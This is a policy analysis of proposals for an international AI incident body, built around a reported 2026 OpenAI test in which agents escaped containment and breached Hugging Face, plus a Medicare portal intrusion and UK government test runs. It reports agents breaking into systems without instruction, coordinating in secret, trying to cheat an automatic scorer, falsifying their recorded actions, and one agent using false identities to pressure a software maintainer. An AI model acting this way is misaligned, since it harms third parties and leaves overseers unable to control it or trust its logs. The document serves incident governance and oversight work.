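# Designs for an international body to monitor AI incidents and misuse

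## Why an international record of AI incidents is being proposed

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Some definitions also include events that nearly cause harm. In 2026, governments, scientists and companies began to argue about who should collect the evidence when an incident crosses a border. For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*. One proposed remedy is a multilateral body, an organisation of many states that receives reports under common rules. The other is bilateral exchange, in which two states or companies pass information directly to each other. Much of the argument goes back to an event in July 2026 at OpenAI, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers.

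### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The company intended to keep the test off the internet, but the agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had instructed them to. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from its own records and, according to The Decoder, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

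Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company made it public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials. When they sent these to Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and that its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, each company had held only part of the evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

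OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May one of its internal teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. Before the breach, it had reported only the software flaw to an outside party, and the security profession has a settled routine for such reports.

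Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first described agents trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

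That correction is a fair argument for giving outsiders access, but these investigators worked under tight limits. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, unpaid, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, though they state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, so readers depend on OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue after 27 June. The logs also need some care, because agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

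### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not know that it had been attacked. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal denied it certain information, but the agent found a way around the restriction and reached files that were not public. The files held only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

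The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, from an email that OpenAI sent to a department's generic address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had told the government. Ministers were not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI's staff gave officials a technical briefing twelve days later, AP reported in *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The email was a notification, a short first warning that an incident has happened. Most of the evidence officials needed to judge how serious the incident was came with the briefing. A government may need the warning long before anyone can supply that evidence.

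Secrecy explains at most part of the 84-day gap. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data on past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face case. For at least six weeks, therefore, nobody could have warned Canberra, and a duty to report would not have changed that. OpenAI did know about the breach for the remaining ten to forty days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that it should have been much quicker and said that AI incidents need reporting norms like those for software vulnerabilities.

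Australia's own agencies had missed the intrusion too. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for the country's cyber security, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, the breach of its own government's portal was five weeks old and still undetected. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show there were also delays in Canberra after the email arrived, so a warning system also needs someone ready to act on its warnings.

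### Near misses, misuse and unsafe behaviour

Government testers have seen the same kind of conduct. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge and found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no harm resulting from the unauthorised activity. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts the finding and rightly warns against reading the figure as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards. The result is still informative because it comes from a test set-up other than OpenAI's.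 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing.

The British runs were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Whether a record includes near misses depends on how it defines an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts all events that did or could have caused harm, which would include the near miss involving the maintainer. A definition that required actual harm would exclude it, and the record would not show that an agent had tried to deceive a stranger.

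All the cases so far are examples of unsafe behaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions that an AI system takes without anyone instructing it to. Misuse is harmful use of an AI system by a person, a group or a state. Three American agencies made a similar distinction in voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026, which separates "control incidents", where an agent breaches its limits without direction from an operator or an adversary, from attacks that an adversary directs. Misuse and unsafe behaviour need different investigations. Investigators of misuse look for a culprit, and victims, police or intelligence services may hold much of the evidence. When the problem is unsafe behaviour, the developer usually has the best evidence, in logs of what the agent did and details of its training.

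The public learned of the recent cases from a victim's announcement, a developer's disclosure, and a government tester's report. Several jurisdictions already have reporting laws, but GovAI concludes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that these laws do not reliably bring incidents to light or lead to independent investigation. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union about the Hugging Face breach, but California officials said the case fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

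The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, already keeps a limited international record of AI incidents, made up of AI-generated summaries of news articles. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classes the Hugging Face breach as an incident because the harm was real rather than potential. Another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK institute, counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. That count is hard to use because it combines systems that lied or ignored an instruction with systems that escaped their users' control, and some of the rise may reflect the attention that followed the Hugging Face news. Even with better counting, a monitor that relies on the press can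 include only what somebody has already published, so in July and August it could not have included the Medicare breach.

### The UN panel's brief

On 21 September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face case. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, makes the most direct argument for a shared record. The panel argues there that the effects of a failure may reach beyond the company or country where it began, and that anyone watching from only one of these places will miss some of the patterns. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel suggested that states may now have to treat AI safety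 as part of their shared security, and not only as something for companies to manage.

The UN panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, but it made no recommendations and did not propose an institution. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is, or when one might happen. Although the incident was the best-documented AI incident of the year, the panel had no inside view of it and relied on what the two companies had chosen to disclose, the METR investigation and wider research.

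*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a technical problem with AI models' goals, and so sidelined ordinary company liability. This criticism is only partly fair. The brief lists failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response (quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*), and the press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel did call the agents' pursuit of their own goals the more serious concern. The disagreement matters for the design of an incident record, because a form with room only for what the agents did would leave out the decision of 27 June to let the test continue.

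Political backing for a more permanent arrangement came the same day. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, twenty-two countries adopted a declaration pointing towards an independent supervisory body, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for states to explore creating an international institution. A letter from scientists followed in October.

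### Four jobs, and who would cooperate

"Monitoring" can mean several quite different kinds of work. A body might pass on notifications to warn whoever could be affected next, which requires speed and a tolerance for false alarms but very little detail. It might record incidents, keeping comparable accounts in one place so that analysts can look for patterns across companies and countries. Eurasia Review suggests that each account give the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The body might also investigate why an incident happened, which requires access to logs and staff. Or it might judge whether somebody broke a rule and decide what should follow.

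The cases call for different items on that list. Australia lacked a warning in August, and even a well-kept archive would not have helped. The UN panel's point about patterns supports recording incidents. In the Hugging Face affair, the largest gap was in investigation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that METR explicitly said its review would not be a comprehensive inquiry into root causes. METR has since urged independent inquiries of that kind. Judging has so far remained with national authorities. The Australian inquiry, for example, is to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

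Combining all of this in one organisation is appealing, but a company that expects a judge to see its report has a reason to include less detail. Wei and Heim list the policy goal first among the seven dimensions of a reporting system, which makes sense because who must report, how fast and with what protection all depend on what the reports are for.

Cooperation is the harder problem. The General Assembly approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against it, although the panel only studies and writes (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American companies, so a body that the United States refused to join might lack the evidence it most needed. Direct exchange requires much less agreement, whether between two companies or between two rival states, as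 in a US–China channel for AI incidents. It worked very well on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials and identified the attacker within a day of the alert. But the email to Canberra, also a direct exchange, came weeks after OpenAI knew. The question is whether one body can get all the parties that hold evidence to cooperate, or whether exchanges between pairs, with each party free to decide what it shares, would in practice bring more of that evidence to the people who need it.

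## What counts as a reportable incident, and when other countries should be told

Both a multilateral body and a pair of states that exchange messages directly need a rule for what to pass on. That rule consists of a definition of an incident and an escalation threshold, which determines when someone must report an incident to a higher authority or another country. Officials have written at least four competing definitions, and the Hugging Face breach would probably not count as an incident under two of them. None of the four includes a test for when to tell a foreign government.

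### Four official definitions

The OECD's definition is the broadest. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It sets no minimum severity, and it includes misuse because it covers "use". The harm must have already happened. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, as Eurasia Review notes. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* adds 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adopt while keeping their own laws.

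The European Union's AI Act covers similar harms but sets a higher threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report these incidents. A model that its developer is still testing internally is not on the market, so Article 73 would not cover its escape. A separate code of practice includes incident reporting for general-purpose models, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

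California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control, and each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

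California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. One injury is enough to make an incident reportable when a developer loses control of a model, although writers sometimes treat the catastrophic-risk figures as the law's general threshold. The definition covers only expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker closely supervised the model throughout would seem to fall outside it, however large the losses. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

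The text makes it fairly clear why California officials placed the Hugging Face breach below their threshold. Nobody has reported an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because the agents falsified some of their recorded actions, but somebody would have to show that the falsification materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

In October 2026, NIST (the American national standards institute), NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The guidance does not require harm for a control incident, which it defines as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task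 or the operator's means of human oversight. An AI system is the source of a control incident, which need not target a computer system as a cybersecurity incident does. An agent can therefore cause one by making an unauthorised payment, without breaking into anything.

The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in, for example, a web page and an agent obeys them, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, calls this a blind spot. The term is also hard to apply in practice, because whoever first notices an attack may, like Hugging Face, not know who or what gave the orders. NIST may fill part of the gap, as it is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according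 to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Is misuse covered? | The British agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Yes, at any severity | Yes | A hazard |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, usually serious harm | Not ruled out | Not covered |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | Mostly at catastrophic scale | Not covered |
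| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | No | No | An incident |

### Near misses

A body that pooled reports using different definitions of "near miss" would file identical events under different headings, as the last column of the table shows. The British agent's failed attempt was a near miss in the usual sense, but under the American agencies' definitions it was a full control incident, because the agent had already acted against a real person without instruction. The agencies reserve "near-miss" for events in which no control incident took place but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

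Sidhu and colleagues find that definitions differ mainly in whether they require realised harm. Most policy definitions do, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Requiring harm keeps the number of reports down and gives a regulator something to check, but it fits poorly with the purpose of an early warning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as a way for authorities to spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, yet the duty to report begins only after a serious incident has occurred.

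Harm is also a weak guide to what another government will want to know. The Medicare breach is hard to place under any of the OECD's headings, yet the Australian prime minister publicly objected to the delay in reporting it. The government's concern was that a foreign company's agent had got past a restriction on a government system, which is much closer to a control incident.

### An eight-step test for escalation

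The definitions leave open when an incident calls for an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a test for this. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as finance and public health, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor works through in order.

1. Causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? An incident that AI did not help to cause goes no further.
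2. Scope: do existing regulations exempt this area, as some do for military use? Exempt incidents go no further. The framework adds no exemptions of its own.
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these sends the incident straight up, even if nobody has yet confirmed harm.
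4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with others inside a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together as a cluster.
5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require countries to coordinate? The assessor considers how and how fast it spreads, and whether an affected country lacks the capacity or information to cope.
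7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? The assessor considers whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society.
8. Near miss: has a narrowly averted incident exposed a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

An incident is classed as "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate, if it meets one of the immediate conditions or if severe harm is spreading across borders. It is classed as "alert", meaning that countries should share information or offer help, if it matters beyond one country without being severe, or if it is a near miss that reveals a wider weakness. All other incidents are classed as "discard", meaning that no international response is necessary. Irreversibility helped to escalate some of the test cases, but the paper is less clear about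 how much it counts in this rule.

The framework leaves out intent. Gomez and colleagues argue that an assessor can rarely establish intent at the start and does not need to know it to decide whether other countries should be involved. Misuse and unsafe behaviour therefore go through the same steps. This seems right for a first warning, and it is an advantage over a definition that depends on who instructed the agent, which investigators can establish later.

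### Ten incidents put through the test

The researchers applied the framework to ten incidents and then varied the details, for example by changing the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents escalated:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage in several countries;
- the mass production of sexualised images of real people, including children, with the chatbot Grok;
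- signs of psychological harm among chatbot users;
- influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency;
- a network of over 280 websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation where AI companies would gather it as training data.

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done limited harm, at Level 2 or 3, but could have reached Level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

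Of the three discarded cases, the alleged ricin plot in India is the most troubling. Indian authorities disrupted it, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The framework's causation step comes before its weapons step, so an unconfirmed role for AI was enough to end the assessment. That is a defensible way to keep rumours out of an international channel, but it handles suspicions poorly when investigators might confirm them a month later. A fourth outcome, "hold and review", would use the degrees of confidence that the causation step already allows.

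Another discarded case was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI was a possible means of detecting that attack, not a cause of it. The remaining discarded case was military.

The counts of five, two and three don't measure the test's accuracy, because the team that designed the test also chose the incidents and applied it, and there was no agreed set of right answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and their account of severity leaves room for that. They say that the Grok and psychological-harm cases escalated because the combined harm was severe enough, but they report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category on the quantified scale. Each reached Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add these together. So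 two of the five escalations seem to rest on the assessors' judgment that the harm was grave. The espionage case is also puzzling, because it triggered immediate escalation although the paper's list of conditions for this doesn't include cyberattacks.

### Why reporting rules miss incidents

The test is more useful for showing where rules fail. Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to the way triggers depend on definitions, and both depend on data that somebody actually holds. They identify four design faults in existing rules.

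Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is what could happen later. A developer can see that its model has helped someone with a weapon or that an intruder has copied its weights, but it usually cannot see what happens next. The people who could see the damage may never learn about the event that led to it. One proposal would allow escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risk and the result. The World Health Organization's rules for a few diseases, such as smallpox, already work this way.

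California's reporting rule covers fewer thefts of model weights than the paper suggests. According to the paper, a theft counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs developers' reports to the state mentions only death or bodily injury, so a theft that led to large financial losses but hurt nobody would not count under that clause. This strengthens the paper's criticism.

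Many small harms can together be grave. At the peak, thousands of unconnected Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might score Level 2 or 3, and an assessor who considered each image separately would never escalate. SB 53 does not provide for combining incidents, and its catastrophic-risk test refers to "a single incident". But financial firms in the EU must combine IT failures that share a root cause. The OECD's definition can cover the Grok case because it includes a "series of events".

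Reporting thresholds can be impossible to test. Before a developer could report a breach of EU obligations on fundamental rights, it would have to work out every obligation that applied, what would breach each one and how a breach would show up in its data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are precise but very high, and a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to thousands of people could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms set more practical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states.

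Harm with no clear beginning is the hardest kind to classify as an incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start date and involves no single event to report. A rule that treated the figure itself as a trigger would require constant reporting, while one that ignored it would miss half a million people. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition and suggest handling it as banks handle fraud losses, which they track against a normal level and escalate when losses rise beyond an agreed tolerance. Developers would first have to agree on categories, then measure continuously, then set limits. At present, OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure of users' "disempowerment" overlap without matching, so nobody can combine them.

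Monitoring for change can miss harm that is already too high when measurement begins, because a steady level will look normal. A regulator would still have to decide what level is acceptable, and countries may disagree.

### Incidents without a single culprit, and military use

The OECD's and the American agencies' definitions can cover an attack by hundreds of agents, such as the one on Hugging Face, because both allow for "one or more" systems. Nobody has to identify which agent led the attack before filing a report. Finding someone to file it is harder. In the case of the agent that attacked a software maintainer, the researchers list both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. No developer had reason to think it was responsible for reporting the attack, and only the victim could report it.

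Sometimes there is a culprit, but no single company can see the whole incident. In an audit by NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, ten major chatbots repeated the disinformation network's stories 33% of the time. Each developer could examine only its own product. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete sharing among developers would not have revealed the GRU's campaigns, because the evidence came from intelligence services, journalists and outside auditors. A body that took reports only from AI companies would miss campaigns of this kind.

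The researchers also tested the framework on the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. The framework excluded the case at the scope step, without assessing any harm, because it defers to exemptions in existing regulations. This meant that a state's own reported use of AI in war was excluded while espionage by a state-backed group was escalated, for reasons unrelated to the severity of the harm. SB 53's catastrophic-risk test similarly excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government.

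States are unlikely to join a body that expects reports on their weapons, so it may have to exempt military systems. But that exemption would also cover a military AI system that acted across a border without instruction. Such an incident could start a conflict, and a quick explanation from the state responsible might prevent one. If a general reporting body cannot receive that explanation, governments need another way to send it.

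### Too many warnings or too few

A low threshold for telling other countries would produce a large number of reports. According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. TechRadar counts more than 80 from company reports and other documented cases. About half reached an outside party. If all 80 had required a message abroad, a foreign government would have received one roughly every day and a half. A small office could manage that, but the count covers only four companies and leaves out ordinary commercial use, where there are vastly more agents. Sidhu and colleagues observe that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who sort them inside companies. Officials who receive mostly trivial warnings from abroad will learn to put them all aside, including serious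 ones.

If the threshold is high, countries will send few messages. Under California's definition, apparently no message would have been sent about either Hugging Face or Medicare. Other countries would miss the chance to learn from near misses, and the staff at both ends would get no practice, so their first real exchange would come during an emergency. A lack of messages is also hard to interpret if two governments have not agreed on a threshold, as in the US–China channel, because neither can tell whether the other has had no incidents or has decided that none qualified.

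The distinction between an alert and an escalation is the most useful part of the eight-step framework, because much of the trouble comes from using one threshold for both. The threshold for an alert can be low because the recipient has little to do, while escalation should be rare because it calls on other governments to act. Both thresholds should also depend on facts that the sender can observe. A developer knows, or can find out, whether its agent got past containment and reached somebody else's system, but it often cannot tell whether the harm abroad was "serious". An alert could therefore be sent whenever an agent breaches a system in another country, as at Medicare, whatever the damage. Escalation could be reserved for cases where the agent is still active or the affected country cannot contain the problem alone.

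Such a rule would work less well for misuse. A developer that bans a user for attempted fraud may not know where the victims are, and companies may ban many such users. Because the pattern across these cases matters more than any single one, a periodic summary would probably be more useful to other countries than an alert for each ban.

### One incident or many

All these thresholds depend on counting incidents, and there is no settled way to do that. Sidhu and colleagues list the unresolved questions: when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm from one model across many people or separate products.

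The British tests could be counted as 19 incidents, one for each unauthorised action, as 10, one for each run in which those actions occurred, or as a single exercise. The Hugging Face case could be recorded as one attack lasting two and a half days, or as an incident that began with the first warning signs inside OpenAI in late May. Only the longer version would treat OpenAI's failure to stop the tests as part of the incident.

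How incidents are counted can decide whether a legal threshold applies. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion refer to a single incident. If a faulty model injured ten people in each of six hospitals, the total of 60 would exceed the threshold only if the six events counted as one incident, so a company would have an interest in counting them separately.

Grouping incidents by root cause is the most promising answer, and the eight-step framework does this within set periods. A short period makes a slow-moving failure look like unrelated events, while a long one lets the cluster keep growing so that nobody can close the case. The cause is also often unknown when the first report arrives, so people must be able to join or split entries later. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more but does not require them to.

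Even the researchers' ten test cases overlap. Their appendix links the GRU influence campaigns to four entries in the AI Incident Database. One of those four is also the only entry listed for the disinformation network, so a single record contributes to two of the five escalations. An international register could avoid this by giving every event its own number and linking it to a parent entry for the shared cause. Analysts could then count events, causes or victims, as long as they stated which they were counting.

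Countries could use such a register without agreeing on everything. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several classification systems can coexist because they answer different questions about the same incident. Agreement on definitions matters more, because definitions determine who has a legal duty to report. The European Commission says it is seeking alignment with the OECD's reporting framework, but a shared form will not help much if one country requires a report of an event that another does not count as an incident.

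## What evidence developers hold, and how they share it now

Usually no single party has all the evidence about a reportable incident. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk (2026). The department had the forms, but an incomplete form does not necessarily show that an AI agent filled it in. Anthropic had the test records, and it told the department. In cases of unsafe behaviour, frontier developers hold most of the evidence an investigator would want. A few laws and some voluntary commitments cover how they share it, but much is left to their discretion.

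### The records an incident leaves

An agent's log lists its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened. A transcript adds the text around those actions, including the user's instructions and often the model's written reasoning. Sidhu and colleagues also want developers to keep organisational records of safeguards, design changes made after release, and how staff approve or escalate decisions. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could use logs to see what OpenAI's agents were doing on 27 June, but they would need organisational records to learn why staff let the test continue.

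| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What disclosure could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of an agent's actions | The developer, or the company running the agent | The layout of internal systems; unpatched weaknesses |
| Transcripts | The developer, sometimes only its customer | Users' private conversations; reasoning that rivals could use as training data |
| Account data, such as payments and network addresses | The developer or a reseller | Users' identities; the developer's methods of detecting misuse |
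| Model version, settings and active safeguards | The developer | Trade secrets; the abilities of unreleased models |
| Test results | The developer, safety institutes, outside evaluators | Dangerous capabilities; ways around safeguards |
| Organisational records | The developer | Signs of negligence |
| Forensic records of an attack | The victim | The victim's own data and security gaps |

Original logs are hard to replace. An agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task, so an investigator who reruns the test may never see the failure again. The investigator also needs the exact model version and settings to rerun the test, and developers replace their models often.

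Developers' records have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues note that a company running a model cannot always monitor what users enter, and that the memory systems of agents working in groups may not record enough to support an investigation. Automatic monitoring also misses some incidents. In one analysis they cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The figure may not apply to agents that break out of tests, but it is a reason to accept reports from users and victims as well as from developers.

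Keeping records as evidence conflicts with protecting privacy. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records of agent activity that it had kept. But a company that keeps every conversation in case it later needs one as evidence also holds a large store of personal information. Replacing names with codes does not fully protect people's privacy, because researchers have shown ways to re-identify them in such data.

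### From a first warning to raw evidence

A developer has options between silence and handing over everything. They fall roughly into five levels, each more revealing than the one before:

1. **Notification.** The developer says that an incident has happened and whom to contact.
2. **Summary.** It describes the agent's task, the boundary the agent crossed, the effects and the containment.
3. **Indicators.** It supplies specific technical details, such as network addresses or stolen credentials, that recipients can look for in their own records.
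4. **Supervised access.** An outsider reads selected raw records, and the developer controls what leaves the building.
5. **Raw evidence.** The developer hands over complete logs and transcripts, perhaps with access to the model.

A useful notification can be short. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) asks that a first report of hacking include the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected, the company's name and a contact. An AI developer could supply most of that without revealing a trade secret.

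More evidence helps with some tasks but not others. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker using only a few indicators, in this case credentials and the name of a server. The 50 petabytes that OpenAI later reviewed would not have helped an official in Canberra find out whether an agent had reached patient records. Investigating causes can require more detailed evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators corrected OpenAI's account of its agents' motives because they could read transcripts, and a summary written by OpenAI would not have been enough.

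Anonymisation makes disclosure easier to accept by removing the identity of the user, the victim or the company that made the report. Anthropic published an account of several incidents without naming the systems involved, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, and the details of the visa case came from a State Department official. Hiding the developer is harder than hiding the victim because there are so few frontier developers. A competitor may be able to guess the company from a description of the model's abilities or of the test it was taking. A confidential report, whose sender is known only to the recipient, is probably more practical than an anonymous one because the recipient can ask follow-up questions.

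A trusted intermediary reads the sensitive evidence and passes on only conclusions or warnings. METR and Redwood staff did this for the public in August, though OpenAI had a say in what they published. An intermediary paid jointly by several companies or appointed by a government would depend less on the company it examines.

Under originator control, whoever supplied the information decides whether it can be shared further. Security professionals use a simple version called the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender attaches a label to the message. Red limits the message to the people who receive it, amber to their organisation and sometimes its clients, and green to a wider professional community. Clear allows anyone to pass it on. Recipients follow the labels by convention, so the protocol suits people who expect to deal with each other again.

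Originator control encourages people to send information, but it can stop a warning from reaching whoever needs it. If a developer sent one government a red-labelled warning that an agent was inside a hospital network in another country, officials would have to ask the developer's permission before telling that country. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a recipient may always warn a potential victim but needs the originator's permission to share the evidence.

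### When the evidence accuses someone else

Unlike evidence of unsafe behaviour, evidence of misuse mainly implicates somebody other than the developer that holds it, though it may also show that the developer's safeguards were weak. A recent example involves distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a more capable one. Lawfare recounts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of it. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look unusual. The evidence is in the links between accounts, which only the developer can see.

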